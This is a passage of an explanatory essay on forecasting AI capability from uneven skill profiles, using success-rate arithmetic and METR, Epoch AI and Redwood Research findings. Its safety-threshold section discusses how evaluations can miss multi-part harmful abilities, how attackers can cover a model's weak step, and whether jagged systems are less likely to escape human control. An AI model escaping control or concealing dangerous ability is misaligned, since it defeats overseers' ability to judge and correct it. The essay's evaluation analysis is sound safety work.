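Real failures are rarely independent. If the jobs where the model fails at mathematics or judgement are also jobs where it fails at tool use, it could complete as many as 40%, its score on the weakest part. If each kind of failure affects different jobs, it could complete none, because failure rates of 5%, 60% and 40% add up to more than 100%. Some overlap seems more likely, since a badly described job is harder at every stage, so the 23% that assumes independence is probably a little low.

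An average also doesn't show whether the model fails on the same jobs every time. Wiblin reports a METR rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% horizon: the model completes about a third of them always, another third sometimes, and the rest never. If the 40% for tool use is the chance of success on each try, five tries and a reliable checker raise it to 92%. If the model can't operate the software in 60% of the jobs, more tries won't help.

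A different tool can sometimes make the weak skill unnecessary. If the software accepts typed commands, and the model gets those right 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole job rises to 54% with no improvement in the model's use of a screen. If a person takes over the tool use and never makes a mistake, the success rate rises to 57%.

If a person is covering the weak step, a later jump in the model's own tool use would reduce the human work in each job without raising the success rate. The success rate would fall slightly, from 57% to 51%, if the employer let the model work alone. A forecaster who tracked only the quality of the finished work could therefore miss the moment when the model stopped needing help.

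### Safety thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger precautions. Morris and colleagues point out that companies use these frameworks to look for spikes in particular abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a complex attack needs several abilities together. The arithmetic of the three-part job therefore applies to attacks too.

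Suppose that a model attempting a harmful task succeeds at its three parts 95%, 2% and 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about 1.1% of the time, and an evaluator who runs 50 independent attempts has a 56% chance of seeing no successes, which would make the model look harmless. If its successor succeeds at the second part 90% of the time and is otherwise unchanged, it will complete the whole task 51% of the time. Testing each part separately would have shown that one weak part caused most of the failures. Evaluators can also complete the weak part themselves and see how well the model does the rest.

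A person who wants to cause harm can do the same thing. If the attacker handles the weak part without mistakes, even the older model succeeds 57% of the time. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be less likely to escape human control, because it depends on people to do what it can't. That is reasonable for a model acting alone, but it gives little reassurance about misuse, where the person making up for the model's weaknesses is the one who intends harm.

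Failure on an easy task is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. The inference often works for people, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus. But in 2025, an AI system won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad while the best models misread most clocks. Failing an easy task is evidence only about other tasks that need the same skill. A model that misreads images may struggle with an attack that requires following what is on a screen, but it may still be able to find a flaw in source code.

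Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both spikes in particular capabilities and the general floor of ability, because a rising floor makes new spikes more likely and helps a model combine its skills. Evaluators who track only the floor could be surprised by a spike.

A low score may also reflect the test conditions. OpenAI's o3 more than doubled its score on OSWorld when a second model found where to click, so o3 already had much of the ability needed for those tasks. Better prompts or a larger budget can have a similar effect. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI completed METR's tasks at about 3% of the cost of a person. A determined user could therefore spend about 30 times as much and still pay no more than a person would charge. The gain might be small, because extra thinking has diminishing returns, but a test on an ordinary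 budget would miss it. Evaluators cannot try every prompt and tool, so a company needs a margin between the score it measures and the score it considers dangerous.

The weakest skill can be the wrong thing to wait for when forecasting AI's effect on research. AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, because researchers can do the steps that the model does badly. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a company risk report for overlooking this possibility. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

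Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A threshold based on research speed would be easier to apply if the company said beforehand how it would measure that speed and how much human help it would count.

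### What to specify

A forecast needs at least a task, a success rate, a list of permitted tools, a cost and a date. Changing any of the first four can move the date by years.

The success rate has the clearest effect, since METR's time horizons are about four times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, and perhaps a hundred times shorter at 99%. If horizons double every four months, going from 50% to 80% success on hour-long tasks will take about eight months, and going from 50% to 99% will take more than two years. People don't reach 99% either, and Epoch AI notes that those METR timed completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, although the way METR paid them encouraged some to give up early. A forecast of human-level reliability should therefore include the human success rate under the same conditions.

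A forecast's description of a task has to include the information the model will receive. Epoch AI uses email as an example. Models have long been able to write a good reply, but a model can't answer a job offer properly unless it's told whether the recipient wants the job, or follow up on a conversation it has no record of. A forecast that "AI will handle email" could come true or fail depending on whether users give the model access to their calendars and past conversations.

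The table shows how a forecaster might fill in each part for office work.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | 200 new office jobs that take a skilled person one to two hours, with all the necessary files supplied and no partial credit |
| Success rate | At least 80% on the first try |
| Tools | Ordinary office software, used only through the screen, with no human help |
| Cost | No more than $20 per job |
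| Date | By 31 December 2027, using a publicly available model |

The forecaster then gives a probability that all of this will happen. A second probability, for the same jobs with typed commands allowed, would show how much the forecast depends on the model's ability to use a screen. A third could be for the same jobs with ten minutes of a person's time allowed on each. If the third is much higher than the first, employers could start using the model for this work well before it can do the jobs alone.
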